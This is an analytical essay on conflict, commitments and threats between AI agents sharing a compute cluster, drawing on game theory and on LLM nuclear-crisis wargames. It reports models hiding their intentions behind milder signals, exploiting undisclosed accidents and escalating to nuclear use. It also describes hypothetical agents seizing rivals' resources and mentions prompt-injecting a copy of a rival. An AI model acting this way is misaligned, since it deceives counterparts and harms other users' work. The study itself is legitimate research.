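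On the cluster, the principals could have A and B fight over a dummy account and treat a mutual lockout as if it had destroyed a night's work. The agents on Anthropic's shared server found a related substitute on their own by holding a performance contest.

The method works only if the delegates take the pretend loss as seriously as a real one. Suppose Bobbesia's delegate realises that a clash is harmless and always demands the desert, while Aliceland's delegate still acts as if war were possible and backs down. Aliceland then gets 0 every time, which may be less than it would have averaged with armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying human delegates according to the altered payoffs. A principal can give a language model the same payoffs in its instructions, but would have to test whether the model acts on them.

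Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to players who do estimate how the others will act. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies versions that rely on promises the other side can check afterwards.

### Races to commit first

Binding commitments can also cause fights. In the original dispute over the week of computing time, A would get 0.5 by fighting and B would get 0.3. If A commits to demanding 0.65 and B sees this in time, B does best to accept 0.35. If B commits to demanding 0.45 first, A does best to accept 0.55. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. If both commit before reading each other's code, their demands add up to 1.1 and they fight.

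The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has warned about such commitment races. *Boomerang* proposes preventing some of them with a protocol in which commitments become binding only after a fixed delay. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this choice on what the others have decided. The delay would give A and B time to notice that their demands clash. However, somebody has to enforce it, and an agent that can bind itself outside the protocol still gains by doing so.

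Commitments can also be incompatible when nobody is racing. Suppose A's program cooperates only with programs that accept a 60–40 split, while B's insists on an even one. Each would stop fighting on terms it considers fair, but no split satisfies both, so they keep fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers could coordinate on the outcomes their programs aim for, or make the programs flexible about which outcome to accept. They also doubt that separately trained agents will understand each other's commitments without such coordination. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments.

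### Automatic retaliation

An agent can also use a program to bind itself to a threat. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argued that states may automate nuclear launches, or threaten to, because they believe it would give them a coercive advantage. An automatic system would retaliate even when a leader might hesitate. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, cite 2026 work by Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device.

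An automatic system will also retaliate by mistake if its sensors are wrong. Horowitz and colleagues call automation brittle because, unlike people, it often cannot take the wider context into account. A human supervisor may not catch the error, since people in a crisis tend to defer to the machine.

Suppose that without the threat of a counter-attack, B would attack A's jobs in 10 percent of weeks and A would lose 5 units each time, or 0.5 a week on average. An automatic counter-attack deters B completely, so it is only ever triggered by false alarms, each of which starts a fight in which A loses 20. The system is worth having only if false alarms occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of weeks.

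Sawada and colleagues propose automating how a state signals its willingness to fight, instead of automating its retaliation. Before the state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a rule that turns that willingness into visible, costly actions. A law or an algorithm then carries out the rule, for example by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. The state still decides whether to fight.

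A can signal its intentions with far fewer resources if a program it cannot override sends the signal. Suppose A gains 3 if B believes that A will defend its jobs this week. If A chooses its own signals, it must give up at least 3 to send a convincing one, because otherwise it could gain by bluffing. Now suppose the program checks how valuable the jobs are and sends the signal. B only needs to be able to see the signal, so a few seconds of processor time can be enough. The signal can even mean that A will back down. If A is determined to fight in nine weeks out of ten, the program uses less processor time by signaling only in the tenth.

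Sawada and colleagues compared this automated signal with a public threat that carries a penalty for backing down. If the penalty can be made large enough, the public threat is better for the defender, but it may commit the defender to a war it would otherwise have avoided. If not, the automated signal is better for the defender and makes war less likely. A malfunction in the signal would mislead the other side but would not itself launch an attack.

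However, the automated signal reveals weakness as reliably as strength. In the game described by Mattsson and colleagues, a weak defender lost far more from exposure than a strong one gained, so a rule like this would have done harm.

### Proving which program is running

All these schemes assume that the program B shows is the one that controls B's actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that proving this is an obstacle. B could show A the exact-match program while running another that always defects, in which case A would cooperate and B would get 4.

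Hardware attestation solves part of this problem. Some processors hold a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for and that ordinary software cannot read. When such a processor loads B's program, it computes a hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever any part of the program does. A sends the processor a new random number, which the processor signs together with the hash. A verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate, then checks that the hash matches the code B showed. The random number prevents B from reusing an answer it recorded while running a different program.

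If everything matches, A knows that a genuine processor loaded that code, but not whether B can also act by other means, such as a second agent on another account. The hash may leave out instructions that the program reads after it starts. Even if the hardware prevents B's principal from altering the running program, the principal can still switch it off, so A can't count on the program to do something later, such as return files that B has locked.

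A must also trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult for a military system whose rival makes the processors. Anyone who obtains the secret key can produce valid signatures for code that never ran. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow.

### Why a network's weights are not a promise

Attestation can also confirm which neural network B uses if the hash includes the network's weights. A then knows which model it faces but not what the model will do. In the exact-match program, a single line of code sets out when it will defect, but a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones encode a promise. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBot would then find no proof and would defect, even if the network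 was going to cooperate.

A could test the model instead, but it cannot try every input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of twenty fragments. B's principal could have trained the model to attack when it reads one particular message. The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and what it has read so far, so A would need to know those.

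Simulation works without a proof, and Cooper and colleagues favour it for programs that are hard to interpret. They add that when language models play such games, the prompts could serve as the programs. If A and B both use the same public model, they could exchange prompts and run each other's. But each would then have a copy of the other on which to practise prompt injection.

B can make a narrower, more easily checked promise by putting a small conventional program between its model and the server. This gate could reject every command that would stop or change A's jobs before noon on Friday, whatever the model requests. A would need attestation for the gate alone, which could be short enough to check line by line. A would also need the administrator to confirm that B has no other way to reach the server. Like the form for truce offers, the gate covers only the acts its designers listed.

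## Whether threats deter a machine

An agent that cannot bind its rival to a deal can still threaten it. In an earlier example, A threatened to cut B's network connection if B seized A's graphics processors. This threat can deter B only if B receives it, understands what would trigger the penalty, and believes that A would carry it out. B must also stand to lose more from the penalty than it would gain from the processors, and expect to keep its connection if it leaves the processors alone.

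The conditions about belief, loss and assurance combine into one formula. Let g be B's gain from seizing the processors and L its loss if A cuts the connection. Let p be B's estimate of the probability that A will cut the connection if B seizes the processors, and q its estimate of the probability that A will do so even if B holds back. B holds back if (p − q) × L is greater than g. In that example, g was 0.3 and L was 0.5. If B is 90 percent sure that A will punish a seizure and trusts A to spare it otherwise, (p − q) × L is 0.45 and B holds back. If B is still 90 percent sure of the penalty but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A will cut it off anyway, the result is 0.25 and B takes the processors.

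If B is a language model, it can read a plain warning from A, but its training against prompt injection may lead it to disregard the instruction "leave my processors alone" along with the information about what A will do. B may also lose the warning later if the software around it shortens its record of a long task.

### Punishing something that can be copied

If A kills B's process, B's principal can start another copy, so B loses only the work it has done since it last saved its progress. To deter B, A has to threaten something that copying doesn't restore, such as B's processor quota, the time left before a deadline, or its principal's money.

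Copies also give an attacker more attempts. Suppose B's principal runs ten copies under separate accounts, and A blocks 90 percent of attempts to seize the processors. If all ten try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. B's principal may be willing to lose the account of each copy that fails in order to get the processors.

A could ask the administrator to withdraw the whole group's quota if any copy attacks. This works if one controller directs all ten copies. If the copies decide separately, it weakens the assurance that a peaceful copy will keep its quota, because another copy's attack can trigger the punishment. If each of the other nine attacks with probability 10 percent, a peaceful copy has a 61 percent chance of losing its quota. With the same gain of 0.3 and loss of 0.5, attacking then adds only about 0.19 to a copy's expected loss, even if punishment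 is certain. The threat fails because this is less than the gain.

### Punishing without a reputation to protect

A would also lose 0.2 by cutting B's connection and would not get the processors back, so A gains from punishing B only if this prevents later seizures. If A loses 0.5 from a seizure, punishing B is worthwhile when it has more than a 40 percent chance of preventing one.

If AI system A threatens to punish system B, it has almost no reason to follow through when its own run is about to end, or when B's next run will start with no memory of the punishment. B can work this out and ignore the threat. A shared log of past disputes, which later agents read before acting, would give A a reason to punish. A program that retaliates automatically would also make the threat credible, but it would sometimes retaliate by mistake.

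An agent with no track record of its own may still have a reputation based on its model. If B knows that A runs on a model that rarely retaliates, B may expect A to give in, even though the two have never interacted.

### Unknown values and deadlines

A could assume that a human opponent would want to avoid injury, prison or a large fine. An AI agent may care about nothing beyond its task, and A may not know what the task is. Cutting B's network connection won't hinder B's task if all the remaining work is on a local disk. If the cluster's job queue shows what B is running and when it is due, A can choose a penalty that would delay that job.

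A deadline can change B's calculation within days. Suppose finishing by noon on Friday is worth 1 to B and finishing later is worth nothing. On Monday, B has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time without A's processors and a 90 percent chance with them, so seizing them is worth 0.1. A penalty of 0.2 would deter B. By Thursday evening, those chances have fallen to 10 and 50 percent, so seizing the processors is worth 0.4 and the same penalty is too small. A penalty that would take effect on Saturday, after the deadline, may not matter to B.

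### Payne's nuclear crises

The fullest test of threats between language models is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two invented states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

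Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal, stating what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different.
4. The program carried out both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game immediately.

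The models chose from 30 actions, each described in words. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a value that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Eight actions were concessions. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions had a value of 0, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, and a limited nuclear strike 450.

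The program also gave each model a record of its opponent's behaviour, which AI agents often lack. The model saw what its opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns, and the program kept reminding it of serious deceptions for longer.

Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

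### How opponents responded to threats

Payne found that nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from announcements to strikes. Payne separately counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them.

The rate was lower after actions of 450 or more, at 18 percent in Payne's text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in a table. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply the 25 percent figure to the actual use of nuclear weapons, which makes nuclear use look more effective than it was in the paper.

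According to these figures, threats seldom forced a retreat, but they may still have deterred escalation. Suppose Beta is shelling the border and Alpha threatens a nuclear strike if Beta launches a full invasion. If Beta keeps shelling but does not invade, the threat may have worked, yet Payne counts it as a failure because Beta did not de-escalate. Payne also does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10 percent would mean the threats helped, while a rate of 40 percent could mean they made matters worse.

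Some of the threats were weak. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often did less than it had threatened. In one game it warned Claude that it would respond to further advances "with appropriate measures", without specifying them. Claude was already using nuclear weapons in that game, while GPT-5.2 had only announced that it might use them.

Claude tended to understate what it was about to do. Below level 200, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time. This helped Claude surprise its opponents, but it could not deter them with harm it kept secret. Across all three models, actions matched signals about 70 percent of the time.

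Under the rules Payne describes, each model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the opponent's action. A signal therefore could not prevent the move it accompanied, although a conditional threat could still affect later turns.

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, which included stopping military activity and proposing a ceasefire. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which was chosen 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also explain the result, because a side would have lost territory by proposing a ceasefire while its opponent attacked.

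### Restraint without a deadline, attack with one

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Claude did better without a deadline than with one. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% |
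| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word. Its opponents believed it and concluded that they could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents in these games, but this did not help because they did not expect it to use them. A record of honesty can therefore make an agent easier to attack if it also shows that the agent does not fight back. An agent needs to be known for keeping its promises both to leave others alone and to respond if they attack.

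GPT-5.2's median highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, judged that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. In another game, Claude was about one point short of outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude read as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game on turn 11.

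These games are consistent with the example of the deadline on the cluster. Holding back keeps a player's other options open while turns remain, but a player that is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back. A threat of later retaliation also has little force when the game is about to end. An opponent that judged GPT-5.2 only by its earlier restraint would miss both changes.

### What the nuclear figures count

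Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons against military targets in 95 percent of games and threatened cities in 76 percent. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Threats against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
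| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high. Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above tactical use, so a model that made such a threat without firing a weapon still counts as having reached tactical use. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened cities before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

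*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or above made up at most 11 percent of any model's choices, so the figures don't mean that models used nuclear weapons on most turns.

### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. After an accident, the instructions prompted the model to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and decided to use that impression to keep territory.

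Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this with the common human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But even a careful opponent would have found it hard to tell accidents from deliberate escalations. Suppose that in 100 turns a player deliberately goes beyond its signal 20 times and has 10 accidents that look the same. Its opponent should give each of these 30 escalations a one-in-three chance of being an accident.

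Admitting an accident might not have helped much either, because a deliberate attacker would also say the attack was unintended. A player could have supported the claim by giving back the territory it had gained, but the models never gave anything back. It would have been more useful for the program to confirm each accident to both sides, because the opponent would then have had no reason to treat it as a change of intentions.

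### Objections to the games

Twenty-one games are too few for precise estimates, as Payne acknowledges. The change in GPT-5.2's results is still hard to attribute to chance. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been in the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also used different stories, so something other than the deadline could have caused the change. The hundreds of individual turns also provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, because each turn depends on the ones before it.

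The game also rewarded winning and gave no points for peace. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post written with AI assistance, argues that the models were only following the rules. This weakens any claim that they are inherently inclined towards nuclear war, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 held back and lost in games that had the same scoring but no deadline. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, whereas Claude's game against itself ended in a knockout on turn 7.

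The prompts encouraged the same behavior as the scoring. According to one, backing down would cause allies to defect. According to another, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that believed this had no assurance, because it expected to be attacked even if it held back. In the formula, q was close to p, so no threat could have deterred it. Claude did doubt the warning. It noted that the intelligence behind it had significant gaps, and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

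The prompts also described Beta's leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini's later explanation of its erratic play quoted that description. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in both. This is good evidence that the models differ, but a prompt can make every model more aggressive and still leave differences between them. The strongest reply is that GPT-5.2 won all four games in the two deadline scenarios that did not threaten its state's existence, and only two of four in the scenarios that did. The language of survival therefore cannot account for all of the change in its play.

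*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents always made actions more aggressive, and that Payne still counted the results as the models' behaviour. The objection is correct for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but it had chosen a final warning in one case and several limited strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both to all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war. Without accidents, GPT-5.2's figure in the last column of the table would fall from 14 percent to zero. The accidents matter less to Payne's other results. They affected about 7 percent of all actions, and they cannot explain why no model chose a concession, because they replaced only actions that were already at the nuclear level.

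Newer models have since replaced all three models in Payne's games, and Anthropic had already released a newer Sonnet model than Claude Sonnet 4 when Payne ran them. Only tests of later models can show whether the results apply to them too.

### Earlier and later tests

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five language models lead countries in simulated conflicts, two years before Payne's study. All five escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms, which led to greater conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions by the need to deter an enemy or strike first.

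*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in these simulations. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, so the basic finding is not limited to one generation of models.

No later study in this group repeats Payne's full design, but three test parts of it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a state in a crisis. The work came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. In each of 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than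 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent may therefore be unable to predict how a model will respond to a threat, even if it knows which model it faces.

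*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last round of a fictional contest over a resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate, and was told that the state's leaders expected to win. The table shows how often four of the models launched a nuclear attack when the instructions were in English.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
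|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 launched almost only when it would otherwise lose and had no later turn, much as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's deadline games. Touchent also found that the language of the instructions mattered. When they were in Japanese, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 17 percent of level games and never when it was winning. The side making a threat would have trouble allowing for this, because it may not know the language of its opponent's instructions.

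GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. In Touchent's English test, it launched every time. GPT-5.2 therefore did not respect the nuclear taboo consistently. The results depend on whether the model is advising or trying to win, whether it will have another turn, and whether anyone can hit back.

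League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the objective directly. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute, and could describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, and they avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

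League and Dawson suggest that objectives may drive escalation more than the models themselves do. They contrast this with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's view that the models' training data contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. Both may be, if an objective to win leads a model to draw on what it learned about coercion in training.

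### From leaders in a game to agents with a task

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues against basing plans or policy on wargames run with language models unless there is an auditable case that doing so is safe. It supports using such games to find weaknesses in AI agents. One danger it lists is that a language model may decide both what each player attempts and what happens as a result. This applies to the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, in which a model generated the consequences of each action. Payne used fixed rules instead, which makes the outcomes easier to check, but the reward for escalation is built into those rules.

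As stress tests, the games show how threats between language models can fail. A model may make vague threats, hide its intentions, mistake restraint for weakness, or stop being deterred by retaliation as a deadline approaches. The games cannot show how often these failures would happen on a computing cluster, where the stakes and choices are different.

An agent defending its jobs doesn't have to impress allies or save a regime, and backing down might delay its work by only a few hours, so it may be readier to make concessions than Payne's presidents were. It can also ask its principal for more time or ask the administrator to step in. But most agents have an explicit objective and many have a deadline, the two conditions associated with more escalation in these experiments. An instruction such as "Finish the images by Friday" is more like Red's final instructions than the open-ended dispute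 that came before them.

The games also provide little evidence about agents that can copy themselves or that have no record of each other's conduct, because no player could restart itself after a defeat or send ten copies into the same dispute, and Payne's program gave each side a record of the other's conduct. A better test would give two agents, A and B, real but conflicting jobs on a shared machine. In half the runs, chosen at random, A would threaten a penalty if B took A's processors. In the rest, A would send a neutral message of the same length. The researchers would compare how often B took the processors in each group. They could then vary whether the penalty fell on B's process, its quota or its principal, whether the agents kept records between runs, and how much time B had left.

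## Backing down when signals are noisy

A threat of retaliation does harm if A carries it out when B has done nothing. Suppose A and B have kept a truce on the cluster for a week, and each will kill a job if the other kills one of its own. One of A's jobs runs out of memory and crashes, and A mistakes this for an attack and kills one of B's jobs. B has kept the truce, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, which A takes as proof that B attacked the first time too. Either agent could end the feud by not retaliating once, but an agent that doesn't retaliate may invite more attacks.

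### How one error becomes a feud

Game theorists study this problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players play many times. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The simplest way to retaliate is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the 63 programs from the second tournament and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the replays, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Borufsen's program mostly played tit for tat but had extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation. Those rules gave it little advantage in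 a tournament where every program's moves came out as intended.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the time, each player does the opposite of what tit for tat requires. A might misread B's move or carry out its own move wrongly. The table shows what happens after one such error.

| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
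| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

The players keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another error, which takes about 50 rounds on average. That error is as likely to make both defect in every round as it is to restore mutual cooperation.

To find the long-run average payoff, let c be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A cooperates if B cooperated in the last round and A makes no error, or if B defected and A makes an error. So c = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c), which gives c = 0.5. Errors are as likely to lead into each of the four possible outcomes as out of it, so all four become equally common. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same average for any error rate above zero and below one half, so making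 errors rarer only delays the decline.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit for tat also answers cooperation with cooperation, but sometimes forgives a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, each error leads to two retaliations on average before a player forgives. That makes three defections per error, so if 1 percent of moves are errors, the players defect about 3 percent of the time.

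The exact calculation is similar to the earlier one. After a defection, a player now cooperates with probability 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.337. The cooperation rate c therefore satisfies c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c), which gives c = 0.337/0.347, or about 97 percent. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.97.

B can exploit A if A forgives too often. Let g be the probability that A forgives. If B defects once and then cooperates again, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. With probability 1 − g, A retaliates in the next round, and B gets 0 instead of 3. B therefore gains overall if 3(1 − g) is less than 2, which happens when g is above 1/3. If B defects in every round, it gets 5 when A forgives and 1 when A doesn't, or 1 + 4g on average. When g is above 1/2, this is more than the 3 B would get by cooperating.

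A has to stay below both limits. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, the largest safe rate of forgiveness is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Per Molander calculated this in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later used it in their simulations of evolving strategies. The encyclopedia gives the result as 25 percent for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the formula gives one third. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, also reports one third as Nowak and Sigmund's figure.

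The table compares several rates of forgiveness. The second column assumes a 1 percent error rate, and the last two assume no errors. B would get 3 a round by cooperating honestly.

| A forgives | Cooperation between two such players | B's payoff if it defects every other round | B's payoff if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 time in 10 | 92% | 2.65 | 1.40 |
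| 1 time in 3 | 97% | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 time in 2 | 98% | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 2 times in 3 | 99% | 3.50 | 3.67 |

Forgiving one defection in ten brings most of the benefit. Forgiving more than one in three adds almost nothing between honest players and lets an opponent gain by exploiting the forgiveness. That limit depends on the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. Raising that payoff from 5 to 5.5 would lower the limit to one in six.

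A should choose at random which defections to forgive, because an opponent can exploit a predictable rule. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, finished ahead of tit for tat in a tournament where each move had a 10 percent chance of being altered. But an opponent that knows this rule can defect every other round and average 4 points a round. Forgiveness also stops working when errors are very common. If half of all moves are errors, A can learn nothing about B's intentions from B's moves, and A does best by always defecting.

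Agents that learn only from their own payoffs may not learn to forgive. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 players, which were simple mathematical learners and not language models, that repeatedly adjusted their strategies to earn more against everyone else. Forgiveness collapsed first in every population. When all players learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied, the slow learners kept rewarding cooperation long enough for generous tit for tat to take over, and players then forgave at close to the highest safe rate. A developer who wants a forgiving agent may therefore have to train for forgiveness directly.

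### Accepting a deserved retaliation

An agent that knows it made a mistake can end the feud without relying on the other side to forgive it. If A kills B's job by mistake and B retaliates, A can accept the retaliation and keep cooperating. B then copies A's cooperation, and the feud ends after one retaliation. Game theorists call this strategy contrite tit for tat. B can safely retaliate against a contrite player, and A gains nothing by faking a mistake, because A would score 5 for defecting and then 0 when B retaliates, which is less than the 3 per round it would get if both cooperated.

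Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even more effectively against those that had, without the risk of exploitation.

Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Two Pavlov players recover from an error in two rounds. However, an opponent that always defects against Pavlov alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations, by contrast, strategies close to Pavlov dominated most of the cooperative populations.

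Contrition works only if A recognises that it was at fault. In the crashed-job example, A believes that B struck first, so it sees nothing to atone for. A can avoid this by checking the system log for a memory error before it retaliates. If it finds the error only afterwards, it can still accept B's next retaliation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a related rule, in which a player changes its strategy only when it recognises its own error and never has to judge whether the opponent's move was a mistake. The models in Payne's nuclear games had information about their own accidents but never made amends.

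### Osgood's small concessions

Forgiveness and contrition work best before a feud has gone on for long. If A and B have been killing each other's jobs for days, one of them has to make a cooperative move that the other has not earned. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this during the Cold War, calling it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. On the cluster, B could apply it as follows:

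1. B announces that both sides would gain from less fighting and that it intends to reduce the tension.
2. It announces a small concession, such as leaving A's jobs alone from noon until ten past, and invites A to match it.
3. It carries out the concession on time, even if A has not replied.
4. If A responds with a concession, B makes a larger one. If A attacks, B retaliates at the same level and no higher.

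B can offer ten quiet minutes while keeping its administrator rights. It can still retaliate at any point during that time, so it loses little if A takes advantage.

A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes Osgood's method and concludes that conciliation can turn hostility into peace in some cases. In a well-known example, President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three governments had been discussing a ban for years and had just come through the Cuban missile crisis, so they might have signed without Kennedy's announcement.

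Researchers have also adapted the method to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its moves and sometimes retaliated when a player exploited it. Another opponent used its announcements to deceive, and a third played tit for tat. In a different laboratory game, an opponent retaliated against a penalty and then made honest promises to cooperate. At first, players cooperated more when the retaliation had matched the penalty than after some other levels of retaliation. This advantage faded, probably because the opponent never punished players who exploited its promises.

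The method's weak point is a pure aggressor, which accepts every concession and returns none. B can limit its losses by deciding when to stop. Suppose B gives up 0.01 of the week with each concession, peace is worth 0.1, and B thinks A is equally likely to be frightened or aggressive. A frightened A responds to a concession 40 percent of the time, and an aggressive A never does. The first concession has a 20 percent chance of success, so it is worth 0.02 on average, twice what B gives up. After three unanswered concessions, the probability that A is frightened has fallen to 18 percent. A fourth would be worth only about 0.007, so B should stop, having lost 0.03.

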